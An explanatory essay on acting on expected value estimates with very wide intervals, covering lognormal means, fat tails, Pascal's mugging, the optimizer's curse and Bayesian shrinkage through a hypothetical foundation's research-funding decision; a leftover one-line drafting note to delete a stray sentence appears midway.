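# Acting on expected value estimates with very wide intervals when research takes a long time

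## What a wide interval around an expected value means

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. Governments, companies, health services and charities calculate expected values to compare projects whose results they cannot foresee, and much of decision theory is about when these comparisons are a good guide to action.

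For some projects, several inputs to the expected value calculation are guesses, and multiplying them together gives a result that could plausibly be a thousand times too high or too low. Research often has this problem, and it can also take a long time. The *lead time* of a research programme is the time from its start to a result that somebody can use, and it may be decades. The *deadline* is the date after which the result no longer helps, for example because the epidemic has already come or the reservoir has run dry. Often nobody knows the deadline in advance.

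Analysts usually express the roughness of an estimate as a *90% interval*, a range that they judge 90% likely to contain the true value, with a 5% chance that the value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. Such an interval is easy to understand around a measured quantity, such as the height of a mountain. It is harder to interpret around an expected value, which is a single number that already averages over everything that might happen. People mean at least four different things by it. On the standard theory, two of them should make no difference to a choice between fixed options today, and the other two can reverse that choice.

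### From money to utility

Under the standard theory, the option with the highest average sum of money is not necessarily the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but a pauper cannot, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has more of them.

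*Expected utility* allows for this. It is the same average, taken over how good the outcomes are for the decision maker instead of over money or lives. For an act *A* with possible outcomes *o*,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of the outcome if the person does *A*, and $U(o)$ is its utility. The same encyclopedia entry works this out for a walker who gives rain a probability of 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which averages 4, so the walker should carry it. Now change the utilities to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a free walk in the sun. The order of preference is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips. Utilities therefore have to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well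 as which is better.

This matters for wide intervals because the utilities already account for aversion to bad outcomes. If a pauper refuses Bernoulli's lottery ticket, his utilities already reflect the risk, so he doesn't need to penalize the ticket again for being a gamble.

### One bet and four kinds of interval

An urn holds 100 balls, some black and some white. A bettor can either draw one ball, receiving 100 units of utility if it is black and nothing if it is white, or take 40 units for certain.

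**(a) The spread of outcomes.** Suppose the bettor has counted the balls and exactly 50 are black. Drawing has an expected utility of 50, which is more than 40, so an expected utility maximiser draws. The bettor will receive either 0 or 100, never 50, so a range from 0 to 100 correctly describes what may happen. That range is no reason to decline, because the utilities already include how unpleasant it is to end up with nothing. Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its part on rivals to expected utility, lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to the theory, and some of these rivals do count the spread in addition to the utilities.

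**(b) Uncertainty about the inputs.** Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two urns, one with 20 black balls and one with 80, and the bettor doesn't know which was chosen. An analyst who calculated the expected utility for each urn would report "20 to 80". But the bettor's probability of drawing black is half of 20% plus half of 80%, or 50%. The expected utility is again 50, and the choice is the same as in (a).

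Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, gives the general rule, using nuclear power plant failures as his example. He treats doubt about a probability as doubt about a "definitive number", which a person would adopt as the probability if they learned it. For a single event, consistency requires using the mean of that number's distribution as the probability, and he warns against using the median. Any decision made without further information also requires the mean, so the width of the distribution doesn't affect it.

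A single bet taken now depends only on the mean, but the width of the interval matters to anyone who can repeat a bet or learn something before choosing. If the bettor draws twice from the same urn, putting the first ball back, the chance of two black balls is 25% with the counted urn and 34% with the urn the coin chose, because a first black ball makes it more likely that the coin chose the urn with more black balls.

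Health economists call randomness in outcomes first-order uncertainty and doubt about a model's inputs second-order uncertainty. *Critical assessment of uncertainty in economic evaluations on influenza vaccines* describes the probabilities that govern outcomes as "themselves uncertain" because someone had to estimate them. *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?*, on drug submissions in Korea, describes a common way to handle this, in which the analyst draws all the inputs at once from chosen distributions and sees how the result changes. The resulting interval covers only the uncertainty the analyst put into those distributions. It leaves out doubt about the model's structure, which the Korean study finds hard even to define, unless the analyst also assigns probabilities to rival models. The averaging argument is sound, but it needs one probability function that covers all these uncertainties,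 and published intervals often leave some out.

Some people think the averaging argument is wrong even for a simple bet. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business goes public. The investor knows very little about the business and guessed a 60% chance, then lowered it to 50% to be conservative. Each bet has an expected value of $50, but Karnofsky puts less weight on the second. He suggests that an investor whose past bets have won only a third of the time should perhaps take the coin bet and refuse the business bet.

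Karnofsky and Howard appear to contradict each other because they mean different things by 50%. Howard's mean is the probability that remains after people have used everything they know. Karnofsky's 50% comes from one line of reasoning, which does not yet account for the investor's poor record. Accounting for it lowers the business's chance below 50% and lowers the expected value, but does not change the coin's chance. Karnofsky holds that the second bet is shakier even when the 50% was meant to include such adjustments. On his own model, however, the discount comes from combining several imperfect views of the bet, so a person who had really finished combining them would have nothing left to discount. His example therefore shows a third kind of interval, around an estimate that has not yet been combined with the other evidence.

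**(c) Error in the estimate itself.** The bettor has to estimate how many balls in the urn are black. Two trial draws, with the ball put back each time, give one black and one white, so the estimate is 50 black balls and an expected utility of 50. Earlier urns from the same supplier averaged 20 black balls, and the bettor gives that experience as much weight as about 18 draws. Pooling it with the two trial draws gives a 23% probability of drawing black. The expected utility of drawing is then 23, so the bettor should take the 40. If 162 trial draws had come out half black, the same pooling would give 47%, and the bettor should draw. The trial draws alone give an estimate of 50 in both cases, but the estimate from two draws is likely to have a larger error, so the bettor should give it less weight.

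The earlier experience is a *prior*, the probabilities that a person holds before taking a particular estimate into account. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for this reading to charitable donors. Its example is a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Hardly anyone would rank the new one higher, but a person who takes each average at face value has to. GiveWell criticises donors who reason that a rough figure is as likely to be too low as too high and can therefore be used as the expected value. This reasoning ignores the prior. It also goes wrong when there are many options, because the one with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. *The optimizer’s curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people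 who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

I suspect is not needed to explain why readings (a) and (c) get mixed up in ordinary thinking.

[Drafting slip: delete the one-line paragraph above, together with this note.]

People easily confuse (a) and (c). *On expected utility, part 2* is an essay on why it can make sense to choose a gamble that will probably fail. A reader's comment on it compares saving one life almost for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which saves ten on average. In a real emergency, the commenter might well save the one because the 1% could be mistaken. This distrust of the estimate can look like a dislike of long odds, but the commenter finds the gamble clearly better if the 1% is beyond doubt.

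**(d) Several expected values at once.** A stranger has filled the urn and guarantees only that it holds between 20 and 80 black balls. The bettor has no earlier urns to go by and no idea how the stranger chose the number. One response is to hold every probability from 20% to 80% at once, as a *set of probabilities*. Drawing then has a set of expected utilities, from 20 to 80. Those below 40 favour walking away, and those above 40 favour drawing. The range is the same as in (b), but the bettor no longer has a coin toss to supply the weights for an average. "Choose the highest expected utility" therefore gives no answer until the bettor adopts a further rule.

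Bradley, in a thesis at the London School of Economics, prefers such sets as a model of uncertain belief and criticises the main arguments for allowing only ordinary probabilities. MichaelA (2020), in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, takes the opposite view, arguing that the trustworthiness of probabilities is a matter of degree, that a very wide distribution can express very low confidence, and that there is no sharp line past which people "have" no probabilities. On that view, the bettor should assign a probability distribution to the possible urns, which turns (d) back into (b).

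The disagreement is about whether the evidence supports the weights or the bettor has made them up. Equal weights seem harmless for the urn, but they are not harmless over a range of several orders of magnitude, because the possibilities can be weighted equally in more than one way. A benefit somewhere between 1 and 1,000 averages about 500 if every amount is equally likely, and about 145 if every tenfold range is equally likely. Someone with no reason to prefer either weighting can't tell whether the expected benefit exceeds a cost of 300.

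### Starting, studying and waiting

Someone with a rough estimate of a research programme's expected value can start the research now, pay for a better estimate first, or keep the money and wait to see what evidence arrives from elsewhere. The better estimate could come from a pilot project or a more careful model.

Research cannot narrow the spread of outcomes in reading (a), because a bettor who has counted the balls has nothing more to learn before the draw. Evidence can reduce the uncertainty in the other three readings, which are doubt about inputs, error in an estimate and a set of probabilities, so it is natural to want that evidence before spending the money. If the research could produce its result immediately and nothing were lost in the meantime, waiting would often be sensible.

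Waiting for better data is riskier when a project has a long lead time. Bradley gives the example of flood defences, which engineers have to design before anyone knows how floods will be distributed in future. Suppose a barrier takes twelve years to design and build. If a town first spends five years collecting data, it will have no barrier until year seventeen. The data may save the town from building the wrong barrier, or one it never needed, but the town will go five more years without protection, and some of the data may come from floods during that time. If the town waits until it is certain, the barrier could come too late to be useful.

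Waiting therefore belongs in the comparison as an option with its own expected utility. People easily leave it out because it requires no signature or budget, and because they tend to think of it as putting off the choice. But the last useful date for starting is the deadline minus the lead time, and that date can pass while everyone still believes the question is open. People will not notice that date passing if they don't know the deadline.

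Suppose a foundation is considering a research programme that costs $10 million. A model estimates that the programme's benefit, if work begins today, is between $0.1 million and $10 billion. This 90% interval covers error in the model's estimate, as in (c), but not luck in the research itself. The lead time may be 5 years or 25, and the foundation does not know the deadline. To begin with, it counts every dollar of benefit as equally good, so dollars can stand in for utility. At the bottom of the interval, the programme loses 99% of the money spent on it, and at the top, its benefit is 1,000 times its cost.

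## How a wide interval moves the average

The foundation has to compare its $10 million cost with an average benefit, but its model gives only a range, from $0.1 million to $10 billion. If the model's error is distributed the way products of uncertain factors usually are, the average is about $14 billion, which is more than the top of the range. The middle of the range is a natural guess for the average, but it is far lower, at about $32 million on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase.

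### Products of uncertain factors

Analysts usually estimate the benefit of research by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that the research succeeds, the number of people it could help, the share of them who will use the result, and the value to each. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent uncertain quantities tends towards a bell curve. When the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, the quantity has a *lognormal distribution*. A lognormal estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, but being ten times too low is a much bigger error in dollars.

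If five independent lognormal factors each have a 90% interval whose top is ten times its bottom, their product has a 170-fold interval. This is much narrower than the 100,000-fold interval that multiplying the five ranges would give, because the factors are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges. It takes something like four independent factors with 300-fold intervals to produce the foundation's 100,000-fold range. The product's interval is wider if the estimates tend to err in the same direction, for example because one optimist supplied them all.

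People often ignore the ranges and multiply their best guesses. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how badly this can mislead. The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of other intelligent life, even though the universe has so many places where it could arise. The number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy is usually estimated with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and how long a civilisation stays detectable.

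Sandberg and his co-authors use a toy model with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the chance of intelligent life at any one star comes to one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. That chance is far too low. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages.

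For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave every factor a distribution that reflected current scientific knowledge. The average number of civilisations came out at 27 million, but the *median*, which the true number is equally likely to fall above or below, was 0.32. The most uncertain factor was how easily life begins, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They point out that their result isn't quite lognormal, because there are only seven factors and this one is so uncertain that its own distribution visibly affects the shape of the result. An analyst who multiplies four guesses should be similarly wary of assuming a lognormal.

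Multiplying best guesses gives the right average if each guess is itself an average and the factors are independent, although the product doesn't show the risk of getting nothing. If the analyst's best guesses are medians instead, the product of lognormal factors is only the median of the result, which can be hundreds of times smaller than the average.

### From the interval to the average

Suppose a lognormal quantity has a 90% interval from *L* to *U*. Its *spread*, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, is

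$$s = \frac{\ln(U/L)}{3.29},$$

because the middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The median and the mean (the average) are

$$\text{median} = \sqrt{L\,U}, \qquad \text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{s^2/2}.$$

For the foundation, *U/L* is 100,000, so the spread is 11.5/3.29, or 3.5. The median is about $32 million, and the mean is 456 times larger, about $14 billion.

The gap between the mean and the median grows very quickly with the width of the interval:

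| Top of interval ÷ bottom | Spread | Mean ÷ median | Chance of a result above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 9 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 50 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 456 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 6,700 | 2% |

On the logarithmic scale, the top of the interval is 1.645*s* above the median, and the mean is *s*²/2 above the median. The mean is therefore higher than the top of the interval whenever *s* exceeds 3.29, which happens for any lognormal 90% interval wider than about 50,000-fold. This is possible because the interval leaves out the best 5% of outcomes, which supply 97% of the average in the foundation's case.

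Under this model, the programme has a 63% chance of at least covering its cost and a 96% chance of producing less than the average. About 70% of the average comes from benefits above $1 trillion, which have about a 1 in 650 chance of occurring. Because the average depends so heavily on the far tail, making the low end of the interval more pessimistic can raise it. If the analyst lowers the bottom from $0.1 million to $0.01 million and leaves the top alone, the median falls to $10 million, but the average rises to about $67 billion. This happens because a lognormal curve is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so a longer lower tail requires a longer upper tail too.

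An analyst who has learned only about the low end should therefore stop using a lognormal. An interval's two endpoints do not determine the distribution beyond them, and when the interval is very wide, nearly all of the average comes from values outside it.

### When the average is infinite

A lognormal distribution always has a finite average. Under a *power law*, the chance of exceeding a value *x* is

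$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a} \quad \text{for } x \ge m,$$

where *m* is the smallest possible value. The average is *am*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. When *a* is exactly 1, outcomes ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range adds the same amount to the average, and there is no last range. Every possible outcome is still finite.

Suppose the foundation keeps its 5% chance of a benefit above $10 billion but replaces the lognormal tail with a power law. With a tail exponent of *a* = 2, the tail adds $1 billion to the average, compared with $14 billion for the lognormal. With *a* = 1, it adds an infinite amount. All three tails are compatible with the same 90% interval.

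These are examples of *fat tails*, in which the probability of extreme values falls so slowly that they dominate the average or make it infinite. Economists define the term differently. Conte and Kelly (2021) class the lognormal as "heavy-tailed", a milder category. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, counts it as fat-tailed because its tail falls more slowly than an exponential.

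In his paper, Weitzman makes the best-known argument that an infinite average can arise in a real policy problem. He asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. That unit is worth more if climate change has made people poor. In his model, its value is proportional to *C*<sup>−η</sup>, where *C* is future consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

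If future consumption is lognormal with a known spread, the average value of an extra unit is finite. But nobody knows the spread, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve for the logarithm of consumption into a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces the power-law decline in probability, so the average is infinite however many observations there are.

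Weitzman then makes the average finite by putting a floor under consumption. The height of the floor depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. His *dismal theorem* is that the average grows without limit as this amount grows. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Aversion to risk does not fade away as consumption approaches zero.
- Nobody knows the scale of the uncertainty, and the prior for it gives large scales a probability that falls only as a power.
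- The evidence is finite.
- Nothing already known puts a useful limit on the damage.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the foundation's $14 billion estimate, even though the tail consists of good outcomes and the foundation is not averse to risk. If its analyst estimated the spread of 3.5 from a limited number of past projects, using a prior like Weitzman's, the average benefit would be infinite.

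In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) thinks these assumptions are too strong. He points out that if the value of consumption becomes infinite near zero, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the probability of impact is 10<sup>−20</sup> or far smaller. He also shows that a fat tail makes the average infinite only if the tail is fat enough and people are averse enough to risk. To measure the tail, he collected data on ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With a power-law exponent of 3, near the middle of his estimates, he calculates that an infinite average would require η to be at least 4, while Weitzman's plausible value is 2.

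The data on output are weaker evidence than the asteroid example. The observations overlap, as Nordhaus acknowledges, and a country in crisis can trade with countries that aren't, so a global catastrophe might have a different tail. Nordhaus also notes that the dismal theorem contains no policies, a point that applies to any choice between options. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, the losses from them would be the same whatever people did and shouldn't affect their choice. The foundation's choice should depend only on the part of the tail that its programme would change.

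Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of the critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agrees that societies would not pay an infinite amount and that the infinity is easy to remove, for example by cutting off the tail. But the answer is then a large number that depends on where the analyst cuts the tail. He argues that even a firm upper limit on warming would not solve this, because nobody knows how much harm extreme warming would do.

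The foundation's numbers support Weitzman's point about the size of the average. If it counts every benefit above $1 trillion as exactly $1 trillion, the average falls from $14 billion to $5.8 billion. With a limit of $10 billion, it falls to just under $1 billion. All three averages are far above the $10 million cost, so this programme beats doing nothing with or without these limits. But the choice of limit determines whether it beats another programme with a reliable benefit of $2 billion.

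### Acting on tiny probabilities

Even a finite average can rest on a probability so small that acting on it seems absurd. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues a story by Nick Bostrom in which a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet. The stranger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return. Pascal gives this a probability of one in ten quadrillion and values the wallet at one happy day. The offer is worth 100 days on average, so he hands over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the stranger could have promised more.

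The case for following the average starts with more ordinary gambles. *On expected utility, part 2* describes someone who is indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. If the first toss succeeds, the larger number is certain, and the same preference makes another toss acceptable. Seven tosses turn one certain life saved into a 0.8% chance of saving 128. Someone who accepts each toss when it comes but rejects the whole series in advance is inconsistent, and can end up paying to switch back and forth.

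About 53 tosses bring the chance down to Pascal's one in ten quadrillion. Anyone who stops before then must reach a point where no prize is large enough to make up for halving the chance of winning. Philosophers call the willingness to keep tossing *fanaticism*, and Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). The essay on coin tosses treats fanaticism as a warning sign, but one that follows directly from combining expected utility with utilities that have no upper limit.

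The argument against this is that the choice then depends almost entirely on the number people are worst at estimating. In a dialogue, Russell asks whether Pascal can protect himself by planning for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. His guess about any mugger is then uninformative, and the true chance is on average about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. A mugger asks for his guess and offers a reward that makes the deal look worth 1.5 wallets according to that guess. If Pascal guessed the higher chance, the deal is really worth only 0.75 wallets, so he should plan to refuse. If he guessed the lower chance, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the deal is really worth more than 7,500 wallets.

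Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and accept those who seem less honest, which he admits is bizarre. Allowing for error changes how large the reward has to be, but some reward is always large enough. Russell does find a practical benefit, which is that people should usually scale down their estimates for long shots, even when nobody is trying to exploit them. People who are equally likely to estimate a small probability ten times too high or ten times too low will overestimate it on average, for the same reason that a lognormal mean exceeds its median.

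The foundation's position is very different from Pascal's, because most of its average depends on chances of around 1 in 650, and people routinely act on risks of that size. Quiggin (2018) notes in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that climate scientists use "extremely unlikely" for probabilities up to 5%, which would cover most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes. But insurers have records of car crashes, while the foundation's 1 in 650 comes from extending a curve beyond the range its analyst was willing to support. A prior may correct for that better than a new decision rule would.

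One such rule is to use a *bounded* utility function, which has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. A one in ten quadrillion chance can then never be worth more than one ten-quadrillionth of the ceiling, so the mugger can't make the offer worthwhile by promising more. The drawback is that large gains close to the ceiling count for almost nothing. Someone who cares about saving lives would have to value a rescue less because many other people were already safe. The result also depends on where the ceiling is set. The foundation's average fell from $5.8 billion to under $1 billion when its limit moved from $1 trillion to $10 billion.

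Another rule is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The foundation's average is $4.9 billion if it counts the best 0.1% of outcomes as worth nothing, and $1.7 billion if it counts the best 1% as worth nothing. The result also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. In a lottery with 2,000 tickets, each of which wins a different prize worth about $1 million, a ticket has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning any particular prize. A person who ignores outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,000 would value the ticket at nothing, although it is certain to win about $1 million.

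Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (its abstract is quoted in a reader's comment on the essay *Expectations are not outcomes*) offers a way to avoid choosing a ceiling or a threshold. It relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Few gambles dominate a safe option on their own. Tarsney argues that many gambles with a higher average do dominate once people include their uncertainty about everything else that affects the world's total value. Gambles whose advantage depends on a small enough probability still don't dominate, so a person who follows this rule may keep the wallet.

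## Correcting an estimate for its own error

An average benefit of $14 billion would be right only if the foundation knew nothing about research programmes beyond its model's output. It surely knows that $10 million programmes very rarely return billions. It may also have noticed this programme only because the estimate was so high, and a high estimate is more likely than a low one to have been inflated by error.

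### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each of them separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler call this the *optimizer's curse*. It gets worse with more options, and the highest estimate rises to an average of 1.54 with ten worthless options and 2.51 with a hundred.

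If the options really differ in value, the best one often has the highest estimate without any help from luck, and the disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because the simulation behind it contained an error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Expected disappointment, corrected | As first published | Chance of picking the best option |
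|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, people who go by the highest estimate choose correctly 73% of the time, yet they still overestimate what they will get by about half a standard deviation. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this difference between choosing well and estimating the payoff accurately in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, prompted by titotal's introduction to the subject, *The best cause will disappoint you*. Gelman considers a decision tree in which chance puts a person in one of several situations, and the person then chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. Picking the option with the higher estimate may be the best anyone can do in each situation. But someone who averages those winning estimates to value the whole tree will systematically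 overvalue it, and this overvaluation is what Gelman means by the curse.

An inflated valuation leads to a bad choice when the alternative is to keep the money. An analyst who has to pay 0.5 to take one of the three worthless options will usually pay, and will lose 0.5 each time. The foundation is in a similar position, but its model's errors are much larger, with a spread of 3.5 on the scale of natural logarithms. If it used such a model to compare three equally good programmes, the highest estimate would typically be about 19 times too high. With a hundred programmes, it would be about 6,500 times too high.

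### The shrinkage formula

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Let θ be the true value of an option. The prior for θ is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation τ. The estimate *x* equals θ plus an error, which follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each θ after seeing *x* is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting *x* if θ were true:

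$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right) \times \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Multiplying the two adds their exponents. The terms in θ are then

$$-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac{1}{s^2}\right)\theta^2 + \left(\frac{m}{\tau^2}+\frac{x}{s^2}\right)\theta,$$

which describe another bell curve. Its mean is the coefficient of θ divided by the bracket in front of θ²:

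$$\text{corrected estimate} = m + w\,(x-m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

and its variance is *ws*². The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, so the corrected estimate lies between the prior mean and the raw estimate. This is *shrinkage*. It pulls a noisy estimate towards the prior, and the noisier the estimate, the stronger the pull. Shrinkage raises estimates that fall below the prior mean, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in a comment on the essay by GiveWell about not taking estimates literally.

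In an example from the essay *How much do you believe your results*, a government runs 2,000 trials of health treatments whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. If the trials' errors also have a standard deviation of 1, *w* is one half, and a treatment that scores 4 is probably worth about 2. The rest of its score is probably luck, even though the trials are unbiased. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, *w* falls to one tenth.

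Shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse because the corrected estimate is the average true value of all options with the same prior and the same raw estimate. Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate introduces no new error, so an analyst with the right prior doesn't need to lower the estimate further for having compared a hundred options instead of three.

Shrinkage leaves the order of the options unchanged when they all have the same prior and the same amount of error, but it can reorder them when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose half of the 2,000 trials have errors of 1 and half have errors of 3. The top scores then come almost entirely from the noisy trials, where luck plays a bigger part. After shrinkage, the ten highest-ranked treatments almost certainly come from the accurate trials. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way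 Reductions* worries that donors face this problem when they compare causes, because the value of AI safety research is much harder to estimate than the short-term benefit of giving people cash.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and wrote its 2011 essay, used the formula to argue that donors should largely ignore rough estimates. In one of his examples, someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that spending the same $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Taking the guess literally would mean letting the child drown and funding the research instead.

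GiveWell illustrates this with a prior that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, so that the true value could easily be zero, the corrected value is about 0.1, so the estimate has practically no effect.

Karnofsky applies this correction to Pascal's mugging. Suppose a claim's estimated value and the standard deviation of its error are both *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which approaches zero as *X* grows. He contrasts this with donors who try to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless. That leaves 0.0001*X*, which still grows without limit as *X* grows, so an arbitrary discount that looks very conservative can be far too small.

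In *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, Thrasymachus (2014) objects that this model ranks options in the wrong order. It corrects an estimate of 10 to about 0.10, but an estimate of 20 to only 0.05, because Karnofsky assumes that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. If the error instead has a fixed size on a logarithmic scale, a higher estimate always leads to a higher corrected value, which is why a large enough promise still persuades Russell's Pascal.

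There is a better case for Karnofsky's falling curve, though. *How much do you believe your results* supposes that the noise in each trial is unknown and gives the size of the error a lognormal distribution. A very high score is then evidence that the trial was very noisy. The estimate of true quality peaks at 0.57, when the score is about 2.8, and falls at higher scores. This happens even without assuming in advance that big claims have big errors, but it does require a prior under which enormous benefits are rarer than enormous errors.

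### The corrected benefit of the foundation's programme

GiveWell's essay works with bell curves and notes that the same analysis applies to lognormal quantities if one takes logarithms first. The foundation has to do this because its model's error covers several orders of magnitude. The model's median is $31.6 million, and its error has a spread *s* of 3.5. Suppose the foundation's prior for programmes of this kind is also lognormal, with a median benefit of $5 million and a spread of τ. The corrected median is

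$$5 \times \left(\frac{31.6}{5}\right)^{w} \text{ million dollars},$$

and the expected benefit is this median multiplied by $e^{ws^2/2}$, because the remaining uncertainty still pushes the mean above the median.

With a prior spread of 1, the weight on the model is 1/(1 + 12.25), or about 7.5%. The corrected median is $5.7 million, and the expected benefit is about $9.1 million. That is less than the $10 million cost, so the foundation should not fund the programme. With a prior spread of 2, the weight is about 25%, the corrected median is $7.9 million and the expected benefit is about $35.6 million, so the foundation should fund it. The decision changes at a prior spread of about 1.08.

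| Prior spread | Range of benefits for 90% of such programmes | Expected benefit from the prior alone | Expected benefit with the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0m to $26m | $8.2m | $9.1m |
| 1.5 | $0.4m to $59m | $15.4m | $17.2m |
| 2 | $0.2m to $134m | $36.9m | $35.6m |
| 3 | $0.04m to $695m | $450m | $146m |

The last two columns partly support Karnofsky. For prior spreads between 1 and 2, the model barely changes the expected benefit, even though its estimate, taken literally, is $14 billion. At a spread of 2 the model slightly lowers the expected benefit, because it raises the median but makes enormous benefits a little less likely, and the second effect is larger. The model changes the foundation's decision only if the prior spread is between 1.08 and 1.18. Below that range the foundation should keep its money with or without the model, and above it the prior alone justifies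 the programme.

But Karnofsky's conclusion that people should prefer well-supported options is harder to justify on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a donor who ignores a rough estimate goes back to expecting a modest average benefit. A sceptical donor with a wide prior on a logarithmic scale can still expect a large average benefit, because a few programmes do extremely well. At a prior spread of 2, the programme is worth funding even though it has only a 45% chance of covering its cost.

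Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, because the errors in those analyses partly cancel out. Suppose the prior spread is 1 and a second model, with independent errors, gives the same median and interval as the first. The expected benefit rises to just under $10 million. A third such model raises it to $10.7 million, and the programme becomes worth funding. If all three models used the same optimistic figure for the chance of success, their errors would not be independent, and the second and third models would add much less.

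### Estimates of distant effects

Estimates of more distant effects usually have larger errors, so a long lead time should mean more shrinkage. *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to measure how much. It uses data from eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, which followed people for 5 to 20 years. The study predicted each trial's long-run results from its short-run results, then compared the predictions with the actual results.

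After correcting for an average bias, the study found that the squared error grew by about 0.0009 a year, with effects measured in standard deviations. The prior has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.054, which is how much the true long-run effects varied. The weight on an estimate of effects *t* years away is then

$$w(t) = \frac{0.054}{0.054 + 0.0009\,t}.$$

On the author's preferred assumptions, 10% of the estimate is left after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years.

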